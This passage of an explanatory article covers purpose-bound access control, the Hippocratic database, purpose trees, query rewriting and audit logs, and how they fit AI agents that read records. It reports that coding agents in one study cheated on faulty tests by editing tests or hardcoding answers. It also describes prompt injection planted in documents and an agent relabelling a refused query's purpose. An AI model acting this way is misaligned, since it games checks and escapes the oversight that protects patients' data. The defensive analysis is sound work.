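# Purpose-Bound Access Control and Audit Trails as a Model for Governing AI Systems' Use of Data

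## Purpose rules, access logs and AI agents: the basics

Purpose-bound access control protects sensitive records by making permission to use a record depend on the reason for using it. A hospital, bank or police force collects data for certain purposes, and its database releases the data only for those purposes. An access log records who or what used which data, when, and for what stated purpose, so that an auditor can later look for uses that broke the rules. The idea of tying access to purpose comes from privacy law, and in 2002 a group of database researchers turned it into a software design.

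AI systems now handle the same kinds of records in two ways. Agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions to complete a task, look up records and send messages on people's behalf. Developers also train AI models on large collections of data, some of it personal. In both cases, someone has to decide what the system may use the data for, and someone has to be able to check afterwards how it was used. The purpose-bound design meets both needs when people query a database. It is much less clear how much of the design still works when the user is a program or when the data goes into a model.

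### Purpose limits in law

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) has the most general version of the rule. Organisations may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not then process it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Lawyers call this purpose limitation. The duty falls on the "controller", the person or body that decides why and how to process the data, so a hospital answers for what its staff and software do with patient records. Two other principles in the same article depend on the purpose. Data minimisation restricts the controller to data necessary for the purpose, and accountability requires the controller to be able to show that it has followed the rules.

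Most of the difficulty is in deciding which purposes are "incompatible". Suppose a hospital collected blood results to treat patients and now wants to use them for something else, without the patients' consent or a specific law that allows it. The GDPR lists factors the hospital must consider, including the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for patients, and safeguards such as encryption. Weighing these factors is a legal judgement. A program that compares purpose labels does not make that judgement, but software can apply it once someone has made it.

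The GDPR already treats scientific research, statistics and public-interest archiving as compatible with the original purpose, provided that the controller adopts safeguards. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of the member states' position on amending the GDPR, would state explicitly that controllers need not run the compatibility test for such uses. The member states agreed their position in October, but negotiations have to wait until the European Parliament settles its own, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The GDPR's existing wording still applies.

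In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) governs health records, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the detailed rules. HIPAA's Privacy Rule lists purposes for which hospitals and insurers may use or disclose health information without the patient's authorisation. According to HHS, these include treatment, payment and "health care operations". Treatment includes referrals between providers, and in one HHS example a primary care provider sends a copy of a medical record to a specialist. Health care operations is a much broader category that includes quality reviews, staff training, business planning and fundraising. How much a rule like this restricts the use of data depends on how narrowly it defines each purpose, and "operations" covers many of a hospital's activities.

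HIPAA also requires hospitals to limit disclosures for payment and operations to the minimum necessary, but it exempts data sent to another provider for treatment, including referrals. Most uses of psychotherapy notes still require the patient's authorisation. The minimum-necessary rule would not stop a doctor in Ohio from sending a specialist nearly the whole file, whereas the GDPR's minimisation principle would limit a doctor in Lyon to what the referral needs.

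The duty to keep logs comes from a separate part of HIPAA, the Security Rule. Its audit-control standard, in the eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* (the US government's online text of the regulation), requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic health information. The standard doesn't list what a log must include, so on its wording a log could show who opened a file and when, but not why. The same section already covers software, since hospitals may give access only to "persons or software programs" that hold access rights. Hospitals must also have a procedure for obtaining records in an emergency. For urgent access, many use exception access, or "break-the-glass", in which a user overrides the normal rules and usually has to write down a reason. HHS plans to amend the Security Rule, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS updates HIPAA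 rulemaking timeframes* (2026), it has moved its target date for the final amendments from May 2026 to July 2027.

### Who is asking, and what for

Most access control depends on who is acting. Under role-based access, an administrator gives each member of staff a role, such as nurse or billing clerk, and attaches permissions to the role. HIPAA requires hospitals to have policies of this kind. Attribute-based access is more flexible. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) describes systems that check attributes of the user, the data and the requested operation, and sometimes environmental conditions, against a written policy. In its example, a rule lets every nurse practitioner in the cardiology department view the records of heart patients. A new nurse practitioner gets access as soon as the hospital records their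 job and department, without anyone rewriting the rule.

That rule would let the nurse open a heart patient's record to prepare a treatment, to settle a bill or to find out how a neighbour is doing. Purpose-based access adds a condition about what the data is for. The purpose can be one more attribute in the policy, so a hospital can combine the two approaches fairly easily. Establishing the purpose is harder. A hospital can look up a nurse's department in its staff directory, but it usually has to rely on the user's stated reason for opening a record.

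*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) illustrates this with a hospital physician who also owns a private practice that runs a novel test on X-rays. The physician sends a patient's record, including an X-ray, to the practice. The purpose could be diagnosis, which counts as treatment, or the physician's profit, and an auditor cannot tell which from the transfer alone. Sometimes the auditor can rule a purpose out. If the physician had sent the record before taking the X-ray, the practice could have done nothing useful with it, so the purpose could not have been treatment.

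### The path of one request

Suppose a hospital doctor wants to refer a patient to a named specialist and writes the letter without using AI. The doctor logs in, asks for the patient's record and gives "treatment" as the reason, which is called the access purpose. The request goes to an enforcement point, which checks it against the rules and allows or blocks it. It checks the doctor's role and compares the access purpose with the record's intended purpose, a label that sets out which purposes the data may and may not serve. If both checks pass, the database releases the record, and the system adds the doctor's name, the record, the time and the word "treatment" to the access log, where an auditor may read them weeks later.

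The log line records the purpose the doctor stated, which may not be the real one. The enforcement point also cannot control the record once it is on the doctor's screen. From then on, professional duty and the threat of discipline govern what the doctor copies into the letter and where the letter goes. This has mostly seemed acceptable for a single doctor writing a single letter.

### The Hippocratic database

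Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2002), in *Hippocratic Databases*, proposed building responsibility for privacy into the database itself. The authors, who worked at IBM, took the name from the Hippocratic Oath, in which doctors promise to keep secret what they learn while treating patients. They drew ten principles from existing laws and guidelines, including the US Privacy Act of 1974.

Six of the principles are about purpose:

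- **Purpose specification:** the database stores, with each piece of personal information, the purposes of its collection.
- **Consent:** the person who gave the information has agreed to those purposes.
- **Limited collection:** the organisation collects only the minimum that the purposes require.
- **Limited use:** the database runs only queries that are consistent with the purposes.
- **Limited disclosure:** no information leaves the database for a purpose without that person's consent.
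- **Limited retention:** the organisation keeps information only as long as the purposes require.

The other four are accuracy, safety, openness and compliance. Safety means security against theft and misuse. Openness lets people see the information the database holds about them, and compliance lets them verify that the database has followed the other principles.

In the design, each query arrives with a stated purpose, the system checks the query before, during and after it runs, and an audit trail records every query for outside auditors. The authors called this a strawman, a first sketch to show directions for further work. They thought privacy would need laws, social norms and markets as well as software. They also left some difficulties open, including how to erase data completely. Deleting a row from a table is simple, but traces of it survive in the database's internal logs and saved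 checkpoints, which the system needs to recover from a failure.

### Agents, tool calls and training

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. Developers connect the model to tools, which are functions such as reading a record or sending an email. A tool call is the agent's structured request to run one of these functions. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call. This repeats until the task is done.

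Suppose the doctor now gives the referral to the hospital's AI agent, asking it to write a letter for this one patient and send it to the named specialist. The agent has tools for searching patient records, opening documents and sending email. The doctor has specified the result but not the steps, so the agent might read only the latest clinic note, or ten years of history. It might summarise a long scan report itself or send it to an outside summarising service.

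In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent work, Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue that this freedom is a central reason agents are hard to authorise. Programmers of conventional software fix the possible sequences of calls in advance, but an agent works out its sequence as it runs. Two sequences that produce the same letter can access different records and disclose them to different parties, so a good letter doesn't prove that the agent stayed within its authority.

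A grant is the part of the doctor's authority that passes to the agent for this task. Its conditions here are one patient and one recipient, and hospital policy sets its outer limits. An approval is a person's explicit consent to one sensitive action, such as sending the finished letter, or to a wider grant. Having a tool does not give the agent permission to use it in every way. The email tool may be able to reach any address, but the grant covers only one. Zhou and Zhang also stress that permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next. For example, permission to read a document does not include permission to transmit it.

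What an agent reads can also change what it does. A language model receives the doctor's instruction and the patient's documents together as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this by planting text in a document, email or web page that the agent then treats as an instruction. A scanned letter might contain a line telling the reader to copy the file to another address. A clerk would probably find that odd and ignore it, but an agent might comply. Zhou and Zhang's principle is that outside material may inform a decision without gaining any authority over it. For instance, an agent can take the specialist's current address from a trusted directory, but nothing in the directory can authorize it to send the letter to a second person.

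Developers create a model through training, in which they run very large numbers of examples through it and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that its output fits the examples better. The finished model can retain pieces of those examples, but it does not store them in a table where someone could find, label or delete a single record. According to the draft from the Council of the EU, models may memorise sensitive personal data, and removing it may be technically impossible or may require re-engineering the model. Forgetting data was already a problem for the Hippocratic database, and it is much harder for a trained model.

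### Matching the parts

Each part of the database design has a rough counterpart in an AI system.

| Database design | AI counterpart | Where the match is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| User | Agent | The agent acts for a person, so two parties stand behind each request |
| Query | Tool call | A query mostly reads data, while a tool call can also send or change it |
| Stated purpose | Task | A purpose comes from a short list, while a task is a sentence that needs interpreting |
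| Access log | Agent log | A list of actions does not by itself show whose authority the agent had |
| Release of data | Training | A recipient gets a copy, while a model keeps traces that are hard to find or withdraw |

In one respect the task is a better basis for control than the purpose, because it is narrower. "Treatment" fits the records of every patient in the doctor's care, but the doctor's instruction names one patient and one recipient. The task is also harder to check. A database can instantly match the word "treatment" against a label, but a person or program has to work out what the task requires to decide whether an old psychiatric note belongs in the letter.

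Of the ways AI systems use data, training fits purpose rules and access logs least well. If a hospital releases a record to the wrong recipient, it can check the log to see what was released and ask for it back. But when a developer trains a model on a thousand referral letters, the purpose labels stay in the database. Anyone who uses the model can then draw on whatever it retained, for purposes nobody had stated when the patients came in.

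## Labelling data with purposes and checking each query

The Hippocratic database was a sketch that did not settle how a computer should compare the purpose of a request with the purposes attached to the data. Byun, Bertino and Li (2004) gave an exact rule in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*. They observed that privacy policies usually list the uses of data, such as billing or customer service, and rarely list the employees who may see it, so their model has a tree of purposes, a label on the data and a purpose for each request. The check is simple enough to run unchanged on an agent's queries. Its weak point is that someone or something has to supply the purpose of the request.

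### The purpose tree

Some purposes contain others. Marketing includes direct marketing, which includes marketing by email. Byun and colleagues arrange purposes in a tree with the most general one at the root, and use the tree of a fictional company as their example:

- General-Purpose
  - Admin
    - Profiling
    - Analysis
  - Purchase
  - Shipping
  - Marketing
    - Direct
      - D-Email
        - Special-Offers
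        - Service-Updates
      - D-Phone
      - D-Postal
    - Third-Party
      - T-Email
      - T-Postal

A purpose's descendants are the purposes below it in the tree, and its ancestors are those on the path up to the root. Both sets include the purpose itself.

In a tree, each purpose has only one parent. The authors considered a looser structure in which a single "Email" purpose could sit under both Direct and Third-Party, but the word "Email" alone would not show whose marketing it was. LinkedIn chose the looser structure for the system that now protects its data warehouses, described in *Data Guard* (Tran, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2025). A purpose in that system can have several parents and inherits the policies of all of them. If those policies conflict, the more restrictive one applies.

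### Allowed and prohibited purposes

Each piece of data is labelled with an intended purpose, which consists of a list of allowed purposes and a list of prohibited purposes. The system expands both lists before it checks a request. Allowing a purpose also allows its descendants, while prohibiting a purpose also prohibits its descendants and ancestors. A request complies if its access purpose (AP) is in the expanded allowed set (AIP\*) and not in the expanded prohibited set (PIP\*).

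In the paper's example, a label allows the purposes Admin and Direct and prohibits D-Email. The allowed set expands to Admin, Profiling, Analysis, Direct and everything below Direct. The prohibited set expands to D-Email, Special-Offers and Service-Updates, plus D-Email's ancestors Direct, Marketing and General-Purpose.

| Access purpose | In the allowed set | In the prohibited set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
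| D-Phone | Yes | No | Passes |
| Analysis | Yes | No | Passes |
| Special-Offers | Yes | Yes, below D-Email | Fails |
| Direct | Yes | Yes, above D-Email | Fails |
| Shipping | No | No | Fails |

Direct fails even though the label allows it by name. An employee who obtained an address for direct marketing in general could then use it for email, so the employee must request a narrower purpose, such as D-Phone. Shipping fails because nobody allowed it.

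The upward rule matters for broad legal categories such as HIPAA's "health care operations". Suppose a hospital's tree has Quality Review and Fundraising under Operations, and a patient asks the hospital not to use their phone number for fundraising. The hospital adds Fundraising to the prohibited list for that number. A clerk who gives "operations" as the purpose is then refused the number, while a clerk who gives "quality review" gets it. Clerks now have to give a narrower purpose to get the number, but the purpose they give may still be false.

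The model does not strictly need prohibitions, because subtracting the prohibited purposes from the allowed ones leaves a list with the same effect. Byun and colleagues keep them because some policies are naturally stated as prohibitions, and because an organisation may need a guarantee that it never uses certain data for a certain purpose. For example, "anything except third-party marketing" takes one allowed entry and one prohibited entry, but without prohibitions the policy has to list Admin, Purchase, Shipping and Direct separately.

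Labels can also differ from person to person. The fictional company promises to use data about children under 13 only to provide the services they request. Its label for a child's name allows General-Purpose but prohibits Admin and Marketing, which leaves Purchase and Shipping.

### The check in binary

A database may have to run this check millions of times, so each purpose is encoded as one bit in a binary number. The paper's second example has ten purposes, A to J, with A at the root. Their bits run in order from A on the left to J on the right. The numbers are written in hexadecimal, a compact notation marked by the prefix "0x".

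For example, a label might allow B and C and prohibit G. B has the descendants E and F, and C has none, so the allowed code has the bits for B, C, E and F. G has the ancestors A and D and the descendants I and J, so the prohibited code has the bits for A, D, G, I and J.

| | Hexadecimal | Bits, from A to J |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed code | 0x1B0 | 0110110000 |
| Prohibited code | 0x24B | 1001001011 |
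| Access purpose E | 0x020 | 0000100000 |
| Access purpose D | 0x040 | 0001000000 |

The computer compares the access purpose with each code using a bitwise AND, which keeps only the bits that are 1 in both numbers. Comparing E with the prohibited code gives zero, so the label does not prohibit E. Comparing E with the allowed code gives 0x020, which is not zero, so the label allows E and the request passes. Comparing D with the prohibited code gives 0x040, so the request fails at once. D would also have failed the check against the allowed code, which does not include its bit.

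### Four levels of labels

An organisation also has to decide how much data each label covers. Byun and colleagues offer four levels:

- **Table:** one label covers everything in the table. The authors use a web server's access log as their example, since its individual entries mean little alone.
- **Column:** every value in a column has the same label. This suits data that the organisation must use to do its job, such as the product in an order, where customers have no choice to make.
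- **Row:** each row has its own label. A customer usually allows or refuses the use of a whole address, so separate labels for the street and the city would only repeat each other.
- **Cell:** each value in each row has its own label. One customer might allow the company to use their name for marketing but not their income, while another allows both.

Finer labels take more space. Labelling a whole table takes one entry in a separate policy table, and labelling by column takes one entry per column. Labelling each row adds two columns to the data table, one for the allowed codes and one for the prohibited codes. Labelling each cell adds two columns for every column of data, which triples the number of columns. The authors expected organisations to need cell labels only for the few items on which people can opt in or out.

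Even the finest level of labelling is coarse for the material a referral agent reads. A clinic note may occupy one cell and contain a diagnosis, a list of medicines and a remark about the patient's marriage. The label covers the whole note, so the database releases all of it or none. LinkedIn's system can hide data inside a cell, but it does so by following a path through structured data such as lists and key-value pairs, and a doctor's prose has no such paths.

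Documents with marked sections are easier to label. The follow-up paper, *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005), describes a scheme in which labels pass down from a type of document to each document of that type, and from a document to its parts. Labels further down can override a "weak" label but not a "strong" one. A hospital could give all psychotherapy notes a strong prohibition on fundraising and a weak permission for referrals, and individual patients could withdraw that permission for their own notes.

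### Rewriting the query

To enforce the labels, the system changes each query before the database runs it, a technique that goes back to the 1970s. Byun and colleagues add a clause to SQL, the standard language for database queries, in which the user gives the access purpose. Suppose the referral agent sends this query to a table with cell labels:

`SELECT diagnosis, medication FROM records WHERE patient = 4417 FOR referral`

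The system removes the last clause and adds a check for each column that the query uses. In simplified form, the database runs this:

`SELECT diagnosis, medication FROM records WHERE patient = 4417 AND complies(referral, diagnosis) AND complies(referral, medication) AND complies(referral, patient)`

If any of the three values in a row fails, the database leaves out the whole row. Row labels work the same way but need only one check per row. With table or column labels, the system can check the purpose before the query runs, and it rejects the entire query if a label does not allow that purpose. A query with no stated purpose counts as a request for General-Purpose. This default is cautious because a prohibition anywhere in the tree also prohibits the root.

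The rewritten query needs the third check, even though the patient number is only there to find the right row, because a query's conditions can reveal data that its output doesn't show. In the paper's example, a user requests the names of customers with incomes above 100,000 for third-party marketing. The labels allow names for that purpose but prohibit incomes. If the system checked only the output, it would return the list of names, and the user would learn that everyone on it had an income above 100,000 without ever displaying the income column.

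Hiding values after the query has run doesn't solve the problem either. *Limiting Disclosure in Hippocratic Databases* (LeFevre, Agrawal and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of Bob, a patient who lets the hospital disclose his name but not his illness. If a user searches for patients with hepatitis and the application blanks out Bob's illness before showing the results, his name still appears in a list of hepatitis patients. The paper's system instead replaces prohibited values with null, SQL's marker for a missing value, before it applies the query's conditions, so Bob's row doesn't match the search.

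Nulls keep the rest of the row available, but they are ambiguous. LeFevre and colleagues note that an application may take a null phone number to mean that the patient has no phone. An agent that finds nothing in the allergy field could make the same mistake and write "no known allergies" in the referral letter. A hospital that hides values from an agent should mark them as withheld. LeFevre and colleagues considered doing this for ordinary databases but rejected it because it would have required substantial changes to the query software.

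Query rewriting is now a standard feature of databases such as PostgreSQL, SQL Server and Oracle, which can all add policy conditions to a query automatically (*Compliance in Databases*, 2026). These products don't come with a purpose tree, but an organisation could use the feature to enforce one. The number of conditions can become a problem, since enforcing 1,000 detailed policies can add as many as 3,000 conditions to one query, according to *Scalable Enforcement of Fine Grained Access Control Policies* (2025).

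### What the checks cost

Byun and colleagues timed their checks on an Oracle database, using synthetic tables of 100,000 to one million rows. They set every label to allow every purpose, so differences in the rows returned could not explain a slower query. Queries took longer with finer labels. With cell labels, the time also rose with the number of columns in the query, while the time added by row labels stayed the same. Increasing the purpose tree from five purposes to 14 made no substantial difference.

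The storage overhead of the labels depends on the size of the data. With 14 purposes, each code takes 14 bits, or 1.75 bytes, and each cell needs two codes. For a row of ten columns and 200 bytes, the labels add 2 × 10 × 1.75 = 35 bytes, or 17.5%. In the tested table with the smallest rows, labels doubled the table's size and caused a very large slowdown. The checks also slowed queries more as tables grew, though an index that stored the result of each check in advance recovered most of the lost time.

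The authors concluded that the overhead was minimal, but they timed only the added checks, not the rewriting of queries. They had not yet written the program that does the rewriting, so they modified each test query by hand. They therefore could not test whether a program would rewrite complicated queries correctly. LeFevre and colleagues used larger tables, of up to 15 million rows, though these were synthetic too. Their rewritten queries sometimes ran faster than the originals, because when only 1% or 10% of people had consented, the database could use an index to skip everyone else.

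Tran and colleagues report figures from real use at LinkedIn, whose system enforces more than 110 policies for more than 50 purposes and protects over 20,000 table accesses a day. In case studies of some critical applications, it added an average of 13.2% to processor time, a noticeable overhead that LinkedIn has accepted.

LinkedIn dropped the part of the 2004 design that stores purposes beside the data. Tran and colleagues object that this forces an organisation to rewrite the data whenever its purposes change, which is impractical in a large warehouse. LinkedIn instead labels data by what it is, such as "employer" or "education", and keeps those labels in a separate catalogue. A policy then links a kind of data to a purpose. For example, advertising queries may use a member's employer only if the member has agreed. When the rules for advertising change, engineers edit the policy without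 changing the tables. This would suit a hospital that adds new uses for AI every few months.

### Where the access purpose comes from

Byun and colleagues describe three ways to establish the access purpose. The user can state it with each query. The organisation can register each application for a purpose, so that every query from the billing program counts as billing. Or the system can infer the purpose from context. If someone in the shipping department uses a particular application during business hours to look up a customer's address, the purpose is presumably shipping.

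The authors chose to have users state the purpose, while acknowledging that this "requires complete trust on the users". In their follow-up, an administrator authorises each role to claim certain purposes, sometimes under conditions. In one example, only those members of the email marketing team whose job is to send service updates may claim the purpose Service-Updates, and only between 9 am and 5 pm. *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) applies conditions to the labels too, adding purposes that are allowed only when those conditions are met. These checks stop a shipping clerk from claiming to do marketing, but they cannot detect an email marketer who claims to be sending service updates while looking up a former partner.

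### When the agent states its own purpose

An agent that writes its own queries can also write the purpose clause. If the database refuses the referral agent's query under "operations", the agent can resend it under "treatment". The role check would not stop it, because the hospital has to authorise a referral agent to claim treatment. The hospital now has to trust a language model where the 2004 model relied on an employee, and an instruction planted in a scanned letter could influence both the query and the stated purpose.

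In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) tested what agents declare when they misbehave. They built a system for coding agents that refuses to run a command unless the agent first gives a reason in its own words and picks one of seven types, such as "collect-info" or "change-state". After each command, the system compares the declared type with what changed in the files. They then gave two open-weight models programming tasks with faulty tests, which the agents could pass only by cheating, typically by editing the test or writing the expected answers into the program.

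The agents cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs. In 44 of the 49, they disclosed the cheat in their stated reasons, sometimes quite openly. The automatic comparison of types with effects caught only three cheats, all of which the agents had also disclosed. The other five went undetected by either method. The automatic check did badly partly because most agents cheated through a file-editing tool, for which the system assigned the type itself.

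The 44 out of 49 figure makes the result look more encouraging for purpose-based access than it is. An access purpose is a word from a fixed list, so it resembles the declared type, which exposed very little. The disclosures came from free text, and human readers had to find them. The agents also had nothing to gain from hiding what they did, because the system accepted any declaration in the right format. In a hospital database, by contrast, the stated purpose decides whether the agent gets the record. A coding agent that claims only to read a file also leaves evidence if it changes the file, but reading a record leaves the database in the same state whether the purpose is treatment or marketing.

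An agent's stated purpose can be useful even if it grants no access. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats an agent's explanation as a set of claims to check against facts that the server holds independently, such as the user's request, the current policy and the actual content of the tool call. A contradiction blocks the action, and missing or uncertain information sends it to a person for review. An explanation that matches gives the agent no access beyond what ordinary permissions allow. In 136 test scenarios, the full system let through none of the 96 serious contradictions. Zhu and Wang wrote the scenarios themselves, so the result shows that the software follows its rules but provides little evidence of how often real agents would produce contradictions that the rules miss.

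Declarations also help reviewers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has drafted a framework in which agents declare their intent before they receive access. According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), the draft's reasoning is that reviewers can then compare what the agent did with a record made before it acted.

### Registering the agent for a purpose

With registration, users don't choose the purpose themselves. At LinkedIn, for example, production jobs access data through service accounts (accounts for programs), each of which has an assigned purpose. A job running under an advertising account gets the advertising version of a table, regardless of the purpose its programmer intended.

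Byun and colleagues thought registration was safe for applications that "can perform only specific tasks", and unsuitable for complex ones that use data for several purposes. A general-purpose agent belongs in the second group, because the access it needs changes with its task, as Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) point out in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*. The hospital's agent may write a referral in the morning and answer a billing question in the afternoon. If the hospital registers it only for treatment, it can't do the billing work, but if the hospital registers it for both purposes, it can no longer tell from the registration which one a given query serves.

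One solution is to run a separate agent, with a separate account, for each kind of work. Another is to register the tools. A tool that returns a patient's current diagnosis, medicines and allergies for a referral has a limited range of actions, like the applications purpose-bound access control was designed for, even if the agent calling it does not. Registering tools would work well for routine referrals but badly for a tool that runs any query the agent writes, because such a tool is as open-ended as the agent.

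A developer can also register a description of the agent's job and use a model to judge whether its behaviour fits. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) tests this approach because a request can use only authorised capabilities and still fall outside the agent's purpose. On more than 10,000 recorded agent runs, its detector had an AUROC of 0.949, which means that, given a random run that broke the limits and a random one that did not, it ranks the pair correctly about 95% of the time. The score was 0.897 when the detector used the agent's raw configuration instead of the description. These are good scores for a detector that examines runs after they finish. But the detector would be a much weaker gate for medical records than the bitwise check, which always gives the correct answer once it has the right purpose.

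### Inferring the purpose from context

Most of the clues that indicated the shipping clerk's purpose are missing for an agent. It has no department of its own and no business hours, and it may use one application for everything. LeFevre and colleagues built a system that infers a query's purpose and recipient from the application that sends it. That inference would fail for an agent that serves the whole hospital through one application.

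Unlike a clerk, an agent receives the doctor's instruction in writing before it opens any record, so a system can read the purpose from that instruction. In *Data Product MCP*, Tonnarelli, Scaramuzza and colleagues (2026) built such a system for company data. When a user asks a question in a chat window, the agent finds a suitable dataset, works out the purpose from the question and files an access request. Depending on the dataset, the system grants the request automatically or passes it to the person responsible for the data. A second language model then checks each query against the terms of use.

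In one demonstration, a user asked who the company's top customers were and got an answer after the data's owner approved the request. In another, a user who already had access asked for a file of top customers for a luxury email campaign, and the system blocked the query because the terms did not permit that use. Both requests were for much the same list, so a user who leaves out the campaign can get the names and write the emails afterwards. The check therefore works best on people who are open about what they want. The evaluation was a survey of 16 experts who had seen a demonstration, so it doesn't measure how often the checking model is wrong. Some of the experts warned against letting language models make security decisions at all.

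*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) makes a more basic objection. A system can never confirm what a person had in mind, so an inferred purpose remains an estimate, unlike a prediction that a tool call will exceed a budget, which the system can check afterwards. The paper criticises a standard from Mastercard and Google for using the name "Verifiable Intent", and argues that systems should show users their level of confidence instead. Inferred purposes can't be proved, but neither can the purposes that doctors and clerks have been stating for twenty years. An auditor can test those statements against later behaviour, and can do the same for an agent.

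For the referral, the hospital can avoid most of the guesswork. The doctor clicks "refer this patient" in the records software, which starts the agent and attaches the purpose "referral" to every query the agent sends. A person has stated the purpose, and the agent cannot change it. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) goes further by turning each user request into a short-lived certificate that narrows what the agent's tools may do, but this requires working out permissions from the task itself. If the hospital checks only the purpose, the agent could still read the records of any other patient whose labels allow referrals. It could also pass on whatever it read, since Byun and colleagues expressly excluded the flow of information after release from their model.

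## Judging afterwards what an access was for

Since the check at the database will accept a false purpose, the hospital also has to audit the access log afterwards. *Privacy through Accountability* describes an algorithm that does part of this work by checking logs against privacy rules written in formal logic. It decides conditions about timing automatically, but returns conditions about purposes and beliefs for someone to check by other means.

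An auditor can also search for every query that used certain data, test whether an action made sense as a step towards the permitted purpose, or look for other records that account for the access. Researchers developed a method for each between 2004 and 2013, before anyone had built agents on large language models.

### Finding the queries that used the data

*Auditing Compliance with a Hippocratic Database* (Agrawal, Bayardo and colleagues, 2004) starts with a patient's complaint. Alice has a blood test at a company that promises not to release patients' data without their consent. She later starts receiving advertisements for a diabetes test and suspects a leak. The company has to find out which of its past queries, if any, disclosed her result.

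The system stores the text of each query, along with the time, the user, and the purpose and recipient, which it takes from the application. It doesn't store the output, because that would slow the database down and the output doesn't always show whose data went into it. An average, for example, contains no names. Whenever someone adds, changes or deletes a row, the system also copies the row to a "backlog" table with the time of the change. An auditor can use the backlog to reconstruct the database as it stood when an old query ran.

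The auditor describes the data of concern in an audit expression, which looks like an ordinary query with the word "audit" in place of "select". To find out whether anyone disclosed the illnesses of people in ZIP code 95120, the auditor writes, in simplified form:

`AUDIT disease FROM customers, treatments WHERE zip = 95120`

The system then searches the log for suspicious queries. A row of data is indispensable to a query if leaving it out would make a difference to the query. A query is suspicious if it uses every column that the audit expression lists and at least one row is indispensable to both the query and the audit expression.

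Suppose someone ran this query:

`SELECT address FROM customers, treatments WHERE disease = 'diabetes'`

The output contains only addresses, but the query uses the disease column to select them, so it meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on who was in the database at the time. With these three patients, it does:

| Patient | ZIP code | Disease | Indispensable to the query | Indispensable to the audit expression |
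|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 95120 | Asthma | No | Yes |
| Ben | 94110 | Diabetes | Yes | No |
| Carla | 95120 | Diabetes | Yes | Yes |

Carla's row makes the query suspicious because anyone who reads the output learns that the person at her address has diabetes. Without that row, the query would have disclosed nothing about illness in 95120.

The definition also avoids some false alarms. Suppose the auditor is instead looking for disclosures of cancer patients' addresses, and Alice has both cancer and diabetes. The query above returns her address, but it isn't suspicious because its output contains no information about cancer. Averages need a special rule. If Alice earned exactly the average salary in her department, removing her row would leave the average unchanged, even though the query used her salary. The definition therefore uses the same query without the averaging to determine which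 rows are indispensable.

The design adds little work to reading data, since the system only has to log the query's text, but it adds more to updating data. In tests on a synthetic table of 100,000 rows, updating the whole table took about ten times as long with the recommended form of backlog, and updating a single row took three to four times as long. The paper calls this acceptable because most databases handle far more reads than updates.

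An auditor can also exclude queries that had a permitted purpose and recipient, which saves reading through thousands of legitimate uses. But if an employee collected addresses for a friend and recorded the purpose as "treatment", an audit that excludes treatment will miss the query. An auditor who suspects false statements has to drop this filter and review many more queries.

### Queries that look harmless one at a time

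Agrawal and colleagues judge each query in isolation and assume that users don't combine the results with outside knowledge, so a user can get around the audit by splitting one query into two. Suppose the audit expression lists both the name and the disease of patient 4417. A clerk runs one query for the patient's name and another for the disease. Neither query uses both columns, so neither is suspicious, but the clerk now knows who has the disease.

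In *A Unified Audit Expression Model for Auditing SQL Queries*, Goyal, Gupta and Gupta describe a later rule by Motwani and colleagues that covers the clerk's two queries. The rule treats a batch of queries as suspicious if some of them together use all the listed columns and share an indispensable row with the audit expression.

Goyal and colleagues let the auditor choose other standards. An auditor might flag only batches that revealed the illnesses of more than a certain number of patients, or treat a salary and a bonus as interchangeable when one reveals the other. The auditor can also specify which version of the data counts, so an audit of ZIP code 95120 might cover only patients who live there now or everyone who has lived there. Earlier systems had interpreted the same audit expression in different ways.

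### Purpose as part of a plan

These audits find the queries that used certain data, but they rely on the purpose recorded in the log. Tschantz, Datta and Wing wanted a definition of purpose that software could test against behaviour. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, they propose that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. Under this definition, a doctor who orders a test as part of a plan to treat a patient has ordered it for treatment, even if the test finds nothing.

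An online survey tested the definition against ordinary usage. The analysis covered 187 people, who read four versions of a story in which a hospital case worker shares a patient's record with an outside specialist. The hospital allowed such sharing only for treatment. When the case worker planned to treat the patient but the specialist failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the rule. When the case worker planned to cut costs but the specialist succeeded, 71% said the case worker had not obeyed it. The result supports the definition, but the stories may have prompted people to think about plans by mentioning them, and a real auditor would have only the case worker's behaviour as evidence.

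To relate behaviour to plans, the auditor builds a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a person's series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. The model lists the situations the person may be in, the actions available in each, and the probability of each result. It also scores every action for how well it serves one purpose, and reduces the value of later scores by a fixed factor, since people prefer results sooner. Software can then calculate the optimal plans, those with the highest expected total score.

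The authors apply this to their example of the physician with a private X-ray practice. In their model, there is a 90% chance that the X-ray shows the problem clearly enough for an immediate diagnosis. If it doesn't, the physician can send the record to the practice, whose test leads to a diagnosis 80% of the time. A diagnosis scores 12 for treatment and the other actions score nothing. If each step of delay reduces the score by 10%, an illustrative figure, the choices have these values:

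| X-ray | Action | Value for treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Diagnose immediately | 12 |
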